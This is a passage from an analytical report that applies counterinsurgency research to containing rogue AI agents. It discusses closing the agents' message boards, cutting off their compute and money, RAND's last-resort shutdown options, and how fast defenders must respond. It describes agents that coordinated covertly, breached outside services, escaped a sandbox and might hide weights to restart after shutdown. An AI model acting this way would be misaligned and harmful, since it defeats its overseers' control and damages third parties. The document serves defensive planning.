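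The paper's main explanation for the drop in attacks is tips from civilians, who could now report insurgents from home without being seen talking to a soldier. The army could also have been tracking insurgents' phones. Tracking should have helped it catch senior insurgents who moved around a district, but it should not have made the area next to a new tower any safer than the rest. Attacks also fell near the towers, which supports the explanation based on tips. This evidence is indirect because the records of tips and intercepted calls are secret.

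Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found the reverse in Africa, where mobile coverage made organized violence more likely. They argued that phones help armed groups recruit and coordinate. According to Shapiro and Weidmann, the study divided the continent into squares 55 kilometers across, and the arrival of coverage raised a square's chance of armed conflict the next year by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Shapiro and Weidmann suspect that some of this increase is in reporting rather than in violence. News of a fight is more likely to get out if witnesses have phones, and journalists often give the nearest city as the location, and cities usually got coverage first.

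Both results could still be right. A tip is useful only if someone can act on it, and many African governments were far less able to do so than the American and Iraqi forces. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, describe how phones help rebels organize but also help civilians inform on them. Bailard (2015) repeated the African analysis by ethnic group instead of by location and found only mixed support for the proposed mechanisms.

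For AI agents, the case for closing a channel depends on who else uses it. Outsiders can see what agents do on a public site and report it. In July 2026, when an agent in a UK government test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, a human maintainer refused to approve it and a member of the public grew suspicious of the code. A private message board like the one OpenAI's agents used has no outsiders watching. Defenders who closed it would not lose any tips, but they would no longer be able to see what the agents were saying there.

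### Switching off the internet

Syria's government repeatedly shut down the internet nationwide during the civil war. Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, compared these blackouts with daily records of people killed by the government. The data run from March 2011 to September 2013, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Killings were significantly higher during blackouts, especially where the army was fighting armed rebels. Gohdes concluded that the government cut communication to stop rebels from coordinating while it attacked them. She also estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded and found no sign that the government used blackouts to hide killings.

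The study shows when the government used blackouts, but it doesn't show that the rebels fought any worse without the internet. The army may have killed more people during the blackouts only because it launched its offensives at the same time.

In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book about digital repression, Gohdes reports that the Syrian government's violence was more precisely targeted where it left the internet on and monitored it, and more indiscriminate where it slowed or cut the connection. This fits the idea that a government loses information about its opponents when it closes a channel, although a government planning to attack a whole town may not need that information.

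*Manipulating Access to Communication Technology* (Mustafa, 2022) found no correlation between national shutdowns or social media bans and the number of people terrorists killed or injured across many countries from 2016 to 2019. Governments may order shutdowns when they expect an attack, which could hide a real benefit. But an earlier study by Mustafa found that in Pakistan, attacks fell on days when the government shut down phone networks and rose the following day, apparently because many attackers had waited.

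An AI agent loses even less by waiting than a person does. So a shutdown of the global internet, which RAND considered as a last resort, would have to continue until defenders had dealt with the agents in some other way.

### What members do when a channel closes

Islamic State supporters used the messaging app Telegram for years. Telegram usually deleted a few hundred of their channels and bots a day, and the supporters opened new ones. In November 2019 it worked with Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete thousands within a few days. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter, 2021) found that the operation badly damaged the network. Supporters tried smaller apps, such as TamTam and Hoop Messenger, but those apps also began removing them. Committed members could still find each other, but they had lost a place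 where large numbers of casual sympathizers could easily join them.

Drug markets on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations, recovered much better. In November 2014 an international police operation called Onymous closed several of them, including Silk Road 2.0. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017) that many dealers retired soon afterward, but prices did not rise, and the trade recovered within about two months as business moved to the markets that were still open.

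Abeer ElBahrawy and colleagues found an even faster recovery in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Marketplaces* (2020). They used records of 133 million Bitcoin transactions to follow users through 24 unexpected closures, some caused by police and others by operators who ran off with the money. Total trade usually recovered within about ten days, and the users who moved to other markets were more active than those who gave up. Most important for AI agents, users tended to move to the largest surviving market, which was such an obvious choice that nobody had to tell them to go there.

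Botnets also need a channel, because the hijacked computers get their orders from servers that the operators control. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over several hundred servers belonging to Emotet, a botnet that had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the previous nine months. The police redirected infected computers to their own servers, and in April used that connection to remove Emotet from those computers. Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takeover, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines that TrickBot already controlled. By March 2022 the security firm Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected computers, far fewer than before the takeover.

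A similar operation in May 2025 had a much shorter effect. Lumma was a program for stealing passwords that its developers rented to other criminals, and Microsoft had found it on 394,000 Windows computers in two months. Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 of the web addresses that Lumma depended on. According to the security firm Trend Micro, attacks were back near their usual level by July. Lumma lost far more business that autumn, after someone published what they said were the personal details of its main developers. Customers stopped trusting it, and many moved to the rival programs Vidar and StealC.

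The police operation against Emotet took away its operators' servers and infected computers together, so they had to start again with somebody else's. After the operation against Lumma, its developers were still free and could set up new addresses for their customers.

Losing a channel disrupts rogue agents less than it disrupted either botnet. A hijacked computer does nothing without orders, but an agent cut off from a message board still has its task, tools and notes, and can keep working alone while it looks for the others.

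### Removing the board instead of the agents

Removing the July agents' message board would have separated almost all of them at once, whereas stopping any one agent left the rest connected. A board is therefore an attractive target, especially for a defender who cannot tell which agents matter most.

However, Greenblatt's report also describes agents using a few other channels, including other parts of the same package store, files on an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. These carried only a small share of the traffic, but one short message giving the location of a new board is enough for a population to recover, provided some agents see it and pass it on.

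OpenAI removed the board when it rebuilt the store in early July. It also withdrew the shared password that agents had used to post, blocked several routes they had exploited and restricted the requests they could make, according to its report. The company then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Less than a day after starting, the next group of agents found a different way to leave messages in the same store.

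The agents probably looked in the store because they could reach few other places. It contained traces of other agents' requests, so a stuck agent that noticed them would realize that other agents were around. Because the agents ran on the same model, several were likely to have the same idea about what to do next, which may be why they founded two boards independently that day.

Agents can meet more easily when they have fewer places to choose from, but they can also find each other on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent in the UK test that left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to use accounts and files it had left behind, and agents in later runs found and used them. The internet has billions of pages, but an agent working on that challenge would look for help on far fewer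 of them. Nobody knows how often agents leave such messages without another agent finding them.

A shared preference for one meeting place can help agents regroup. Suppose 1,200 agents lose their message board and each looks in one of 1,000 places where they might start another. If they choose at random, each agent will, on average, pick the same place as about one other. If 30% think of the same place first, 360 agents meet there immediately. The rest can join much later because the messages will still be there.

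A defender could reduce meetings between agents by never letting them share anything they can write to. A company can do this inside its own systems by giving each agent a separate copy of every service, but not on the open internet, where anyone can leave a comment under a news story.

### Coordinating without any messages

Even if defenders closed every channel, agents could still coordinate to some extent, as people can. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York City, with no time or place arranged and no way to communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points. They need not be better than the alternatives, as long as each person expects the other to think of them.

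People can also match by accident because they have similar tastes. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden separated accidental from deliberate matching in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). When they asked people to name any flower, 35% said "rose". When they asked others to name the same flower as an unknown partner, 67% did. The chance that two people would both say "rose" was therefore about 12% (0.35 squared) in the first group and about 44% in the second.

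Copies of a language model should match each other by accident more often than people do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, shows that even different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. The researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. The models were not trying to match, so the similarity is evidence of shared habits rather than a plan.

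Deliberate coordination is harder. *Subversion Strategy Eval* (2024), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, tested whether models could work out how to get around safety measures when their instances shared no memory. Some tasks required an instance to predict what its copies would do, or to misbehave at a carefully chosen rate so that the group would escape notice. None of the models did well in more than two of the eight test environments, even with considerable help. They were much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the result offers little reassurance about newer models.

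Dividing up work is especially hard for identical agents, because they have to make different choices. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl had groups of agents try to guess numbers that added up to a hidden total. The agents could not talk to each other, and after each round they learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Groups of identical agents showed little coordination. Agents complemented each other better when Riedl gave each one a different persona and told it to think about what the others might do.

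Rogue agents could also divide up work by choosing jobs at random. If 1,200 agents each pick one job at random from the same list of 1,200, about 63% of the jobs get done, because some agents pick the same job. This would work fairly well for searching 1,200 companies for weaknesses, but poorly for building something that needs every part to work.

Copies of an agent that all read the same news could treat a particular public event as the signal to act, as Beam expected his phantom cells to do. Defenders cannot block this signal without hiding the news from everyone. It works only if the agents already agree on what the event means, either because they reason alike or carry the same written plan.

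Without messages, agents cannot share a discovery. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a serious weakness on a given day. There is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will find it that day. With a shared board, all 1,200 could then exploit it within minutes. Without one, an average of 1.2 agents would know about it at the end of the day.

The attack on Hugging Face depended on discoveries of this kind. One agent found working credentials on July 10 and posted them. The next day it found a way into Hugging Face's data, which set off the rush to join. Even without a board, the agents might all have thought of attacking Hugging Face, since each wanted to learn about the grader, but they could not all have guessed the same passwords.

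Agents cut off from each other would also struggle to correct a plan. An agent that discovers a trap cannot warn the others, and copies that reason the same way are the most likely to fall into it. The July agents warned each other after one volunteer's experiment apparently killed its run. Without the board, other agents could have kept repeating the mistake.

### Closing a channel or watching it

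Defenders may prefer to leave a channel open for a while if they can read it. How long they need to watch depends on how often members use it. If each member posts at random times, an average of *r* times per day, the share of members who post at least once in *t* days is 1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

| Time spent watching | Members who post once a week | Members who post ten times a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 34% |
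| 6 hours | 4% | 92% |
| 1 day | 13% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 99% | Nearly all |

The July agents sent an average of nearly 60 messages and files each over about five days, so ten a day is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, a company watching an AI board could identify most of its members in an afternoon, while police watching a cautious human network may need weeks. In practice the company would need longer, because some agents post constantly and others hardly at all. Agents that only read don't appear in the messages, though whoever runs the server may be able to find them in its records.

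Watching also becomes less useful over time. In the right-hand column, it identifies 34% of the members in the first hour but only about 3% more in the seventh. Meanwhile, the agents keep sharing discoveries and may become able to do more harm. Waiting a full day on July 11 to identify the last few members would have let the attack spread to almost everyone on the board.

Watching a board requires someone who understands what they see and has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' boards in May and June, but nobody stopped the agents, so the company had the disadvantages of leaving the boards open without the benefits of watching them.

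When defenders control the machines the agents run on, they can watch the board briefly, list its users and stop them all at the same time. Closing the board first would warn the agents and leave them running. Defenders should also save a copy of the board before closing it, as OpenAI did when it took the store offline on July 5. The copy can reveal members that nobody noticed at the time, which passwords the agents have and which weaknesses they know about.

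The choice is harder with self-hosted agents, because defenders may be able to reach the board but not its members. If they close it, the agents will probably move to another channel, which may be encrypted or run by a company that does not cooperate. The Telegram case suggests that closing the board can still be worthwhile. New members also have trouble finding a board that is hard for defenders to find, and the July board grew because stuck agents came across it while looking for something else. A population forced onto an obscure channel might keep its existing members but lose most of its recruits. Losing recruits matters less if the population grows by copying itself, because an agent can give each copy the new address.

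Some messages, such as a working password for a hospital's computers or instructions for making a biological weapon, are too dangerous to leave up, however much defenders might learn from them. Defenders who host the board may be able to remove only those messages, though agents might notice the gaps. If they can't, or if a single attack could be catastrophic, they should close the board immediately. They should also close it if they can neither read the messages nor see who is using it, because they then have nothing to gain by waiting.

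Police have sometimes closed one channel while secretly monitoring another. In June 2017 Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a dark-web drug market, and kept it running. In early July other police forces closed AlphaBay, the largest market of the time. AlphaBay's users looked for somewhere else to trade, and the number of people joining Hansa each day rose about eightfold. The Dutch police recorded the newcomers' activity for a few weeks and then closed Hansa too.

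The same approach might work better against AI agents, because a company that holds their weights can first test the closure on copies of the model. It could give the copies a board, take it away and record where they look next, then start monitoring those places before closing the real board. The prediction would be less reliable for agents that had agreed on a secret meeting place. Agents might also suspect a trap and avoid the obvious place, but if they all did, they would have more trouble finding each other.

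## Denying computing power, money and access

An insurgency that has lost its leaders and radios can keep fighting if it has weapons, money and somewhere to hide. Governments have therefore put much of their effort into cutting off supplies, and two large comparisons of past wars suggest that this was worthwhile.

### What insurgents could not do without

*Paths to Victory* (2013), by Christopher Paul and colleagues at RAND, covers 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. The researchers wrote a history of each war, scored it on nearly 300 factors, and used the scores to test 24 ideas about how governments win. They left 12 wars out of the statistics, mostly because they thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome.

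One idea was that a government should reduce the insurgents' "tangible support", meaning their supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and safe places to operate from. In the remaining 59 wars, all 28 governments that won had substantially reduced this support, compared with two of the 31 that lost. Popularity mattered less, since governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut the insurgents' supplies but the insurgents stayed popular. The three governments that had most of the public behind them but failed to cut the supplies all lost.

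In The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), Paul explains that governments persuaded local people to stop helping insurgents, guarded their borders, and used diplomacy to turn foreign backers away.

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), an earlier RAND study of 89 insurgencies, found that insurgents with a state sponsor won about two-thirds of the wars that had a clear winner. When the sponsor withdrew completely, they won only a fifth. Unreliable support could also be a handicap. In Angola, more than a dozen countries helped the rebel group UNITA, but none backed it steadily, and a rival with consistent support overtook it. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the study also found that a sanctuary helps insurgents more when the host offers it willingly.

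These studies have weaknesses. *Paths to victory*, Paul's short article on the method, explains that the team often drew new factors from the histories and then tested them on the same wars. With 300 factors, about 15 would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none mattered. The result for tangible support is much too strong to be such a fluke. But cutting support, like capturing leaders, may partly be a result of winning, since a government that takes territory also takes the insurgents' recruits, taxes and hiding places. The study scores each government on the decisive phase of its war, when this problem is worst.

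The figures on foreign sponsors are somewhat better evidence, because a sponsor may stop paying for reasons unrelated to how the group is doing. But sponsors also abandon groups that are losing. Connable and Libicki caution that their findings are correlations, and that taking away one thing, such as sanctuary, will not necessarily change the course of a war.

### What agents need and who controls it

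Security researchers have begun to plan for "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which could run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human oversight. To last that long, the agents would have to set up their own computers, coordinate with each other, obtain computing power and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defenses improve. Agents working for a criminal gang could rely on people for some of this work, such as restarting them after a shutdown, but that contact would make the operation easier to trace.

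*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) instead lists five physical systems an AI depends on, which it calls "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, robots, production and electricity. They are roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but might survive in one place with fewer.

The agents of 2026 depend on people to make, house and repair the hardware they run on, so their needs are similar to what a small company pays for each month. Robots and factories would matter most to an AI trying to do without people. The times below are rough estimates that assume the defender already knows what to cut off, which may take much longer to find out.

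| What agents need | Who controls it | Time to withdraw it | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model | A few AI companies | Seconds to minutes | Another company's model or an open-weight one |
| Rented hardware | Many cloud and hosting companies | Minutes to hours | Another host or hijacked machines |
| Hijacked hardware | Owners who mostly do not know | Days to months | More hijacked machines |
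| Accounts and passwords | Whoever runs each service | Minutes | New or stolen accounts |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Hours to weeks | Theft, or hardware that costs nothing |
| Electricity | Utilities and building owners | Minutes at one site | Machines elsewhere |

Services can easily revoke agents' access to accounts, but the agents can easily find others. Revoking the agents' credentials ended the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But the agents had used exposed logins to get into at least four public services during the attack, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of the American congressman Ted Lieu. Each service could close only its own accounts. Finding leaked passwords and resetting them before anyone misuses them is more effective than closing misused accounts, because it removes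 many possible replacements at once.

Freezing money works slowly. A thousand instances that each rent a chip for $1.50 an hour spend $36,000 a day, so $100,000 in reserve would keep them running for almost three days after their income stopped. If the money is in cryptocurrency and the agents hold the keys themselves, no bank or exchange can freeze it until they try to convert it. Agents on hijacked machines pay no rent, so a freeze would barely affect them.

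Cutting the electricity to a site stops every rogue agent running there, even if nobody knows which machines the agents are using, but it also stops everyone else's work at the site.

Most of the substitutes in the table are worse than what they replace. A population that moves from rented servers to hijacked ones has to keep breaking into machines, gets weaker chips, and loses a machine whenever an owner notices. Replacing one resource also tends to use up another. An agent that loses access to a company's model needs more hardware to run its own, and renting that hardware takes money and accounts. Defenders should therefore gain more by cutting several supplies at once than by cutting them one after another, which gives the agents time to adjust.

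### The choke point at model companies

A choke point is a resource or service that many members of a population need and few parties control. The company's model is an obvious choke point for a provider-dependent population, but a self-hosted population has no equivalent.

For example, suppose each company the agents rely on has a 95% chance of cutting them off within a day, independently of the others. If only three companies offer a model good enough for the agents, there is an 86% chance that all three will cut them off. If the agents run their own weights on servers they could rent from any of 100 companies, the chance that all 100 will cut them off is 0.6%. On average, five would still be hosting them. That would not eradicate the agents, but it might contain them quite well if those five companies had few chips to rent.

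Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reported that AI companies were building emergency shutdown mechanisms, and that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. That doubt is strongest for self-hosted agents, which their developer cannot switch off.

Even at a choke point, a company has to tell rogue agents from paying customers. Suppose it serves ten million agents, of which 1,000 are rogue. A detector that catches 99% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 990 rogue agents and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Cutting off every flagged agent would therefore interrupt about ten legitimate agents for every rogue one stopped. The company could instead slow the flagged agents down and ask whoever pays for them to verify their identity. Banks already have to run these "know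 your customer" checks, and some security researchers want cloud and AI companies to run them too, under rules that also cover customers who turn out to be AI agents.

Agents that lose access to a company's model can switch to an open-weight one. In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best public models by months. Suppose the gap is six months, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. Agents that had to switch would then manage tasks only about a third as long as before. That would be a serious handicap for agents trying to evade defenders, but it would last only about six months, until new open-weight models matched the model they had lost. Defenders would need to use that time to fix the weaknesses that the agents had been exploiting.

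Switching also changes the hardware the agents need. A harness that calls a company's model can run on a cheap rented server or an old laptop. The strongest open-weight models need a server with several high-end chips, although one such server can run many instances at once. A population that switches therefore has to find more powerful hardware or settle for a smaller, weaker model. The whole population would then depend on a few servers, which gives defenders new targets if they can find them.

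### Hardware that nobody is watching

Controlling chips would be the most direct way to limit a self-hosted population, since it can grow only as far as its hardware allows. Some proposals borrow from the controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons ingredients. Governments would monitor shipments of high-end chips, keep inventories and require chips that can report their location. AI companies would guard the weights of their strongest models as states guard other dangerous secrets.

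Such controls could work fairly well on the chips needed for the largest models, because those chips are expensive and few companies make them. They would do little about the household devices that small models may soon be able to run on. They also take years to set up, and chips already sold without tracking would stay untracked.

RAND's finding about sanctuary suggests treating willing and unwilling hosts differently. The owner of a hijacked server usually wants the agents removed once told about them, so defenders mostly need to find the machine and contact the owner. But some hosting companies attract customers by ignoring complaints about them. A population that found such a host would have something closer to sanctuary in a friendly neighboring country. Defenders would then need a court order, pressure from the host's government, or help from the larger networks that connect the host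 to the internet.

Security researchers group the defenses against highly autonomous agents into four layers. Defenders can delay the spread of dangerous models, strengthen likely targets, detect the agents at work, and disrupt operations in progress. Limits on computing power and payments are a form of disruption, but strengthening targets also denies agents resources, because they can no longer take over a server once its owner patches it. Hospitals and local utilities often lack the staff to keep up with patches, so helping them would protect vital services and deny agents free hardware. For detection, the researchers suggest decoy systems that attract agents and reveal how they behave. They describe all of these defenses as starting points that nobody has yet shown to work against such agents.

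### Last resorts

If a population has spread so widely that no company or court can reach most of it, the remaining options are the three drastic ones considered in RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes an AI far beyond any agent known in 2026, one that threatens catastrophe, can survive without human maintenance and has spread or is about to spread around the world.

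One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse would induce high voltages in wires and circuits, though nobody on the ground would feel a blast. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimeter conductor, enough to destroy many small components. But each detonation would produce a field that strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 weapons, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The weapons could not all go off at once, because each detonation would disturb the atmosphere for an unknown time.

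Buildings weaken the electromagnetic pulse. Windowless metal walls would cut the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may be among the better-protected buildings. Power lines are much more exposed because longer wires pick up more energy. The pulse might therefore black out whole countries without destroying the chips the AI was using. Vermeer sees no way to find out whether this would happen without trying it.

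Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and might respond in kind. The AI might also recover from backups or protected machines before people did, in which case the attack would have crippled the defenders.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The companies that run its backbone could stop announcing the routes that tell data where to go, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together. Automatic systems might also undo the change.

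It would be easier to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run them, nine of them based in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

Vermeer considers disconnecting the physical internet the most robust approach but also the least feasible. There are more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest ones would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would keep working.

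An internet shutdown would interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that many utilities depend on. At best it would stop the agents from spreading and coordinating. Every agent would keep running where it was, and people would have to organize the search without the internet. The agents might cope with being cut off better than the searchers, since agents can keep working alone and some can coordinate without messages.

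The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and waste computing power there, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue AI and delete it.

Both the vermin and the hunter/killer would have to break into other people's computers, and the vermin would slow or stop whatever the owners were doing. A built-in off switch would help with recovery, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A more serious problem is that a hunter/killer may need as much independence as the rogue AI to beat an adaptable opponent, which could leave people with two AIs out of control. If the defenders kept their AI under tighter limits, they might make up for it by giving it whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI had to find hardware wherever it could.

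Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, although AI tools seem more promising than the other two. This conclusion doesn't cover local measures, such as cutting power to a data center. Vermeer deliberately left these out and notes that they would probably be better whenever defenders can identify specific targets. The study also assumed that one country would act suddenly and alone. Agreements made in advance with other governments and companies would make more options available, including many smaller, simultaneous shutdowns.

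Gruetzemacher is also less pessimistic about networks, arguing that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI even if the agents kept spreading, but doubts that a hunter/killer would be much use at the start of an emergency, because it cannot immediately take away the electricity, chips or connections that the rogue depends on. It would be more useful later, for finding the remaining copies.

Gruetzemacher sorts responses by severity. The mildest affect at most one data center. Middle-level responses shut down cloud regions, parts of the network, or robots. The most severe shut down electricity and production, which would probably cut billions of people off from medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve these for an AI about to take power from humanity. Middle-level responses depend on the AI using systems that the authorities can reach. A large population of fairly weak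 agents on household devices might not rely on such systems, even though each agent would be easy to defeat.

### Does indiscriminate force backfire?

Governments fighting insurgents have often harmed bystanders too, with poor results. Paul and colleagues at RAND tested an approach they called "crush them", which combined escalating repression with collective punishment. Of the 33 governments that used it, 23 lost. Governments that focused almost entirely on destroying the insurgents won 32% of the time, while those that also addressed the reasons for the revolt won 73%. (Those percentages imply 25 victories, although the study's scorecard lists 28.) An earlier analysis of 30 of these wars found that governments using repression tended to win phases of a war but not the war itself (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*).

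Some of this may reflect desperation, since a losing government is more likely to turn to collective punishment. The usual explanation is that punishing a village gives its people a reason to join or hide the insurgents.

Burning a village can leave insurgents with more recruits, but shutting down servers mostly does not help rogue AI agents in this way. A company that loses its servers may be furious, but its anger does not create new rogue instances, and the shutdown leaves the agents with fewer machines to run on.

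Bystanders still matter because defenders need their help. Owners of infected machines have to report them and let someone clean them, cloud companies have to act on warnings before a court forces them to, and other governments have to cooperate across borders. People who lost a week's income to a false alarm may ignore the next warning or find ways to keep their machines connected. This is closer to what happened when villagers stopped giving tips to an army that had mistreated them.

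A broad shutdown could also affect ordinary agents much as recruitment does. Most of the agents that found the July message board had been stuck, and if a company suddenly blocked the tools that millions of its customers' agents relied on, many of them would be stuck too. Some might try to get around the block, especially if nobody had told them it was deliberate. No one has tested this, but defenders could easily reduce the risk by telling agents clearly that the work has been called off and that stopping counts as success.

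Preparation can reduce the harm a shutdown does to people. Gruetzemacher recommends protecting supplies of food and medicine and building spare capacity into the power system, so that leaders can order a shutdown without expecting it to kill large numbers of people. If they expect a shutdown to be disastrous, they may wait until the agents are too widespread for it to work.

### Turning things back on

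The harm a shutdown does to bystanders also creates pressure to end it early. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring service before dealing with the surviving agents would put defenders back roughly where they started. Defenders should therefore follow containment with "threat neutralization", which removes the remaining agents before anyone restores the resources the AI needs to operate.

Neutralization can be simple if the incident was an accident. When ordinary agents have fallen into a harmful pattern by reacting to each other, switching off whatever connected them may be enough. It is much harder to neutralize agents that expect a shutdown and prepare for it. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that stores its weights in pieces on many household devices, along with a simple program that follows the news and restarts the AI when the authorities relax their controls. The restarted AI would also have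 learned from the first attempt.

The surest remedy is to replace the infected computers and network equipment and never restore the old systems. Gruetzemacher thinks people would accept this only after a nearly existential disaster. A cheaper approach would be to restart data centers in a "safe mode" that allows checks but little else.

Defenders could also restore one region at a time and watch it before restoring the next. How long they need to wait depends on how fast the agents can copy themselves. If the number of copies doubles every two days, one surviving copy becomes about 130 in two weeks, which defenders should be able to notice and remove while the other regions are still offline. But if it doubles every six hours, it reaches that level in less than two days. Defenders would miss a copy that stays inactive for a month in either case, so they would have to keep looking after every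 region was back online.

In *Paths to Victory*, governments that beat insurgencies typically also had to keep fighting for almost six years after their good practices began to outnumber their bad ones. Connable and Libicki found that defeated groups sometimes went quiet and returned when conditions improved, as Peru's Shining Path did. Stored copies of an agent could return too. Their passwords and methods of attack would go out of date in the meantime, but cheaper chips and stronger open-weight models may also become available, which would make it easier for any surviving copy to start again.

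## Acting fast enough

Defenders may have only hours to stop a population before it grows too large to remove, though they can take weeks to restore services after a shutdown. A response has four stages: detection (noticing that something is wrong), attribution (working out who or what is responsible), decision and execution.

The whole process can take years against human networks. The FBI spent about three years on its AN0M operation, mostly building the phones, waiting for criminals to adopt them and reading their messages. Carrying out the takedown can also be slow. After police took over the Emotet botnet's servers, they needed about three more months to remove the malware from infected computers.

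AI agents leave much less time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out thousands of actions over one weekend, according to The Week's *Are rogue AI agents the next catastrophic threat* (2026). The best published timings come from a later, smaller incident. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from its sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

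| Stage | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agents leave their first notes, May 12 | OpenAI staff see a message board, May 26 | 14 days |
| Decision | Staff see the board, May 26 | OpenAI takes the package store offline, July 5 | 40 days |
| Attribution | Attack on Hugging Face begins, July 11 | OpenAI connects its agents with it, July 20 | 9 days |
| Detection | Agent reaches the chatbot, September 20 | Alert | 12 minutes |
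| Decision and execution | Alert | Staff end the run | 2.5 hours |

In September, about nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. Attribution took no time because the agent was running in OpenAI's own sandbox.

Outsiders wait longer because they often learn of an incident only when the AI company tells them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the police did not find out for about two months. The tip did little harm, but the owner of a breached system cannot reset passwords or look for further damage until somebody reports the breach.

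Reporting has since become faster. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework, which came out in mid-September. The company published its account of the September 20 incident within five days.

### Methods that assume a slow opponent

Some methods that work against people depend on people acting slowly. An informer may need years to gain a group's trust, and then has to pass on what he learns. Stakeknife's weekly meetings with his handlers were frequent enough in a conflict that lasted decades. But an informer who reported weekly on the July agents could have reported the three-day attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. Since those agents trusted newcomers, defenders could have placed an informer quickly, but they would have needed software to read its reports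 as they arrived.

Mapping a network works only if the network changes slowly enough relative to the mapping. Suppose investigators discover links at a steady rate while members drop old links and form new ones. Let *m* be the time the investigators spend mapping, divided by the time in which half of the links disappear. When they finish, the share of mapped links that still exist is (1 − 2^(−*m*))/(0.693*m*).

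| Half of the links disappear in | Time spent on the map | Share still accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A year | Six months | 85% |
| A day | A week | 20% |
| A day | An hour | 99% |

Even the 85% map could miss enough hubs to leave a large network connected. The last row is more encouraging for defenders. A network that changes daily is no harder to map than one that changes yearly if the investigators speed up by the same factor. A company that can search its own records may be able to do this, but investigators who have to ask a foreign hosting company for each set of records cannot.

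Removing a leader disrupts a group mostly before a replacement takes over. If a group relies on one leader at a time, takes an average time *R* to replace each one, and loses the replacement a time *D* after it takes over, it has no leader for a fraction *R*/(*R* + *D*) of the time. For example, a human group that takes two months to choose each new leader, and loses that leader six months later, has nobody in charge for a quarter of the time.

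Agents that can hand over their notes in ten minutes would have a coordinator more than 99% of the time, even if defenders caught one every day. To leave them without a coordinator a quarter of the time, defenders would have to catch each replacement within half an hour. Defenders that fast could probably stop the ordinary members too.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A quick response can make things worse if defenders are wrong about who they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which players had to respond to an attack without knowing who was behind it. RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025, with different players each time. In each two-hour session, players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

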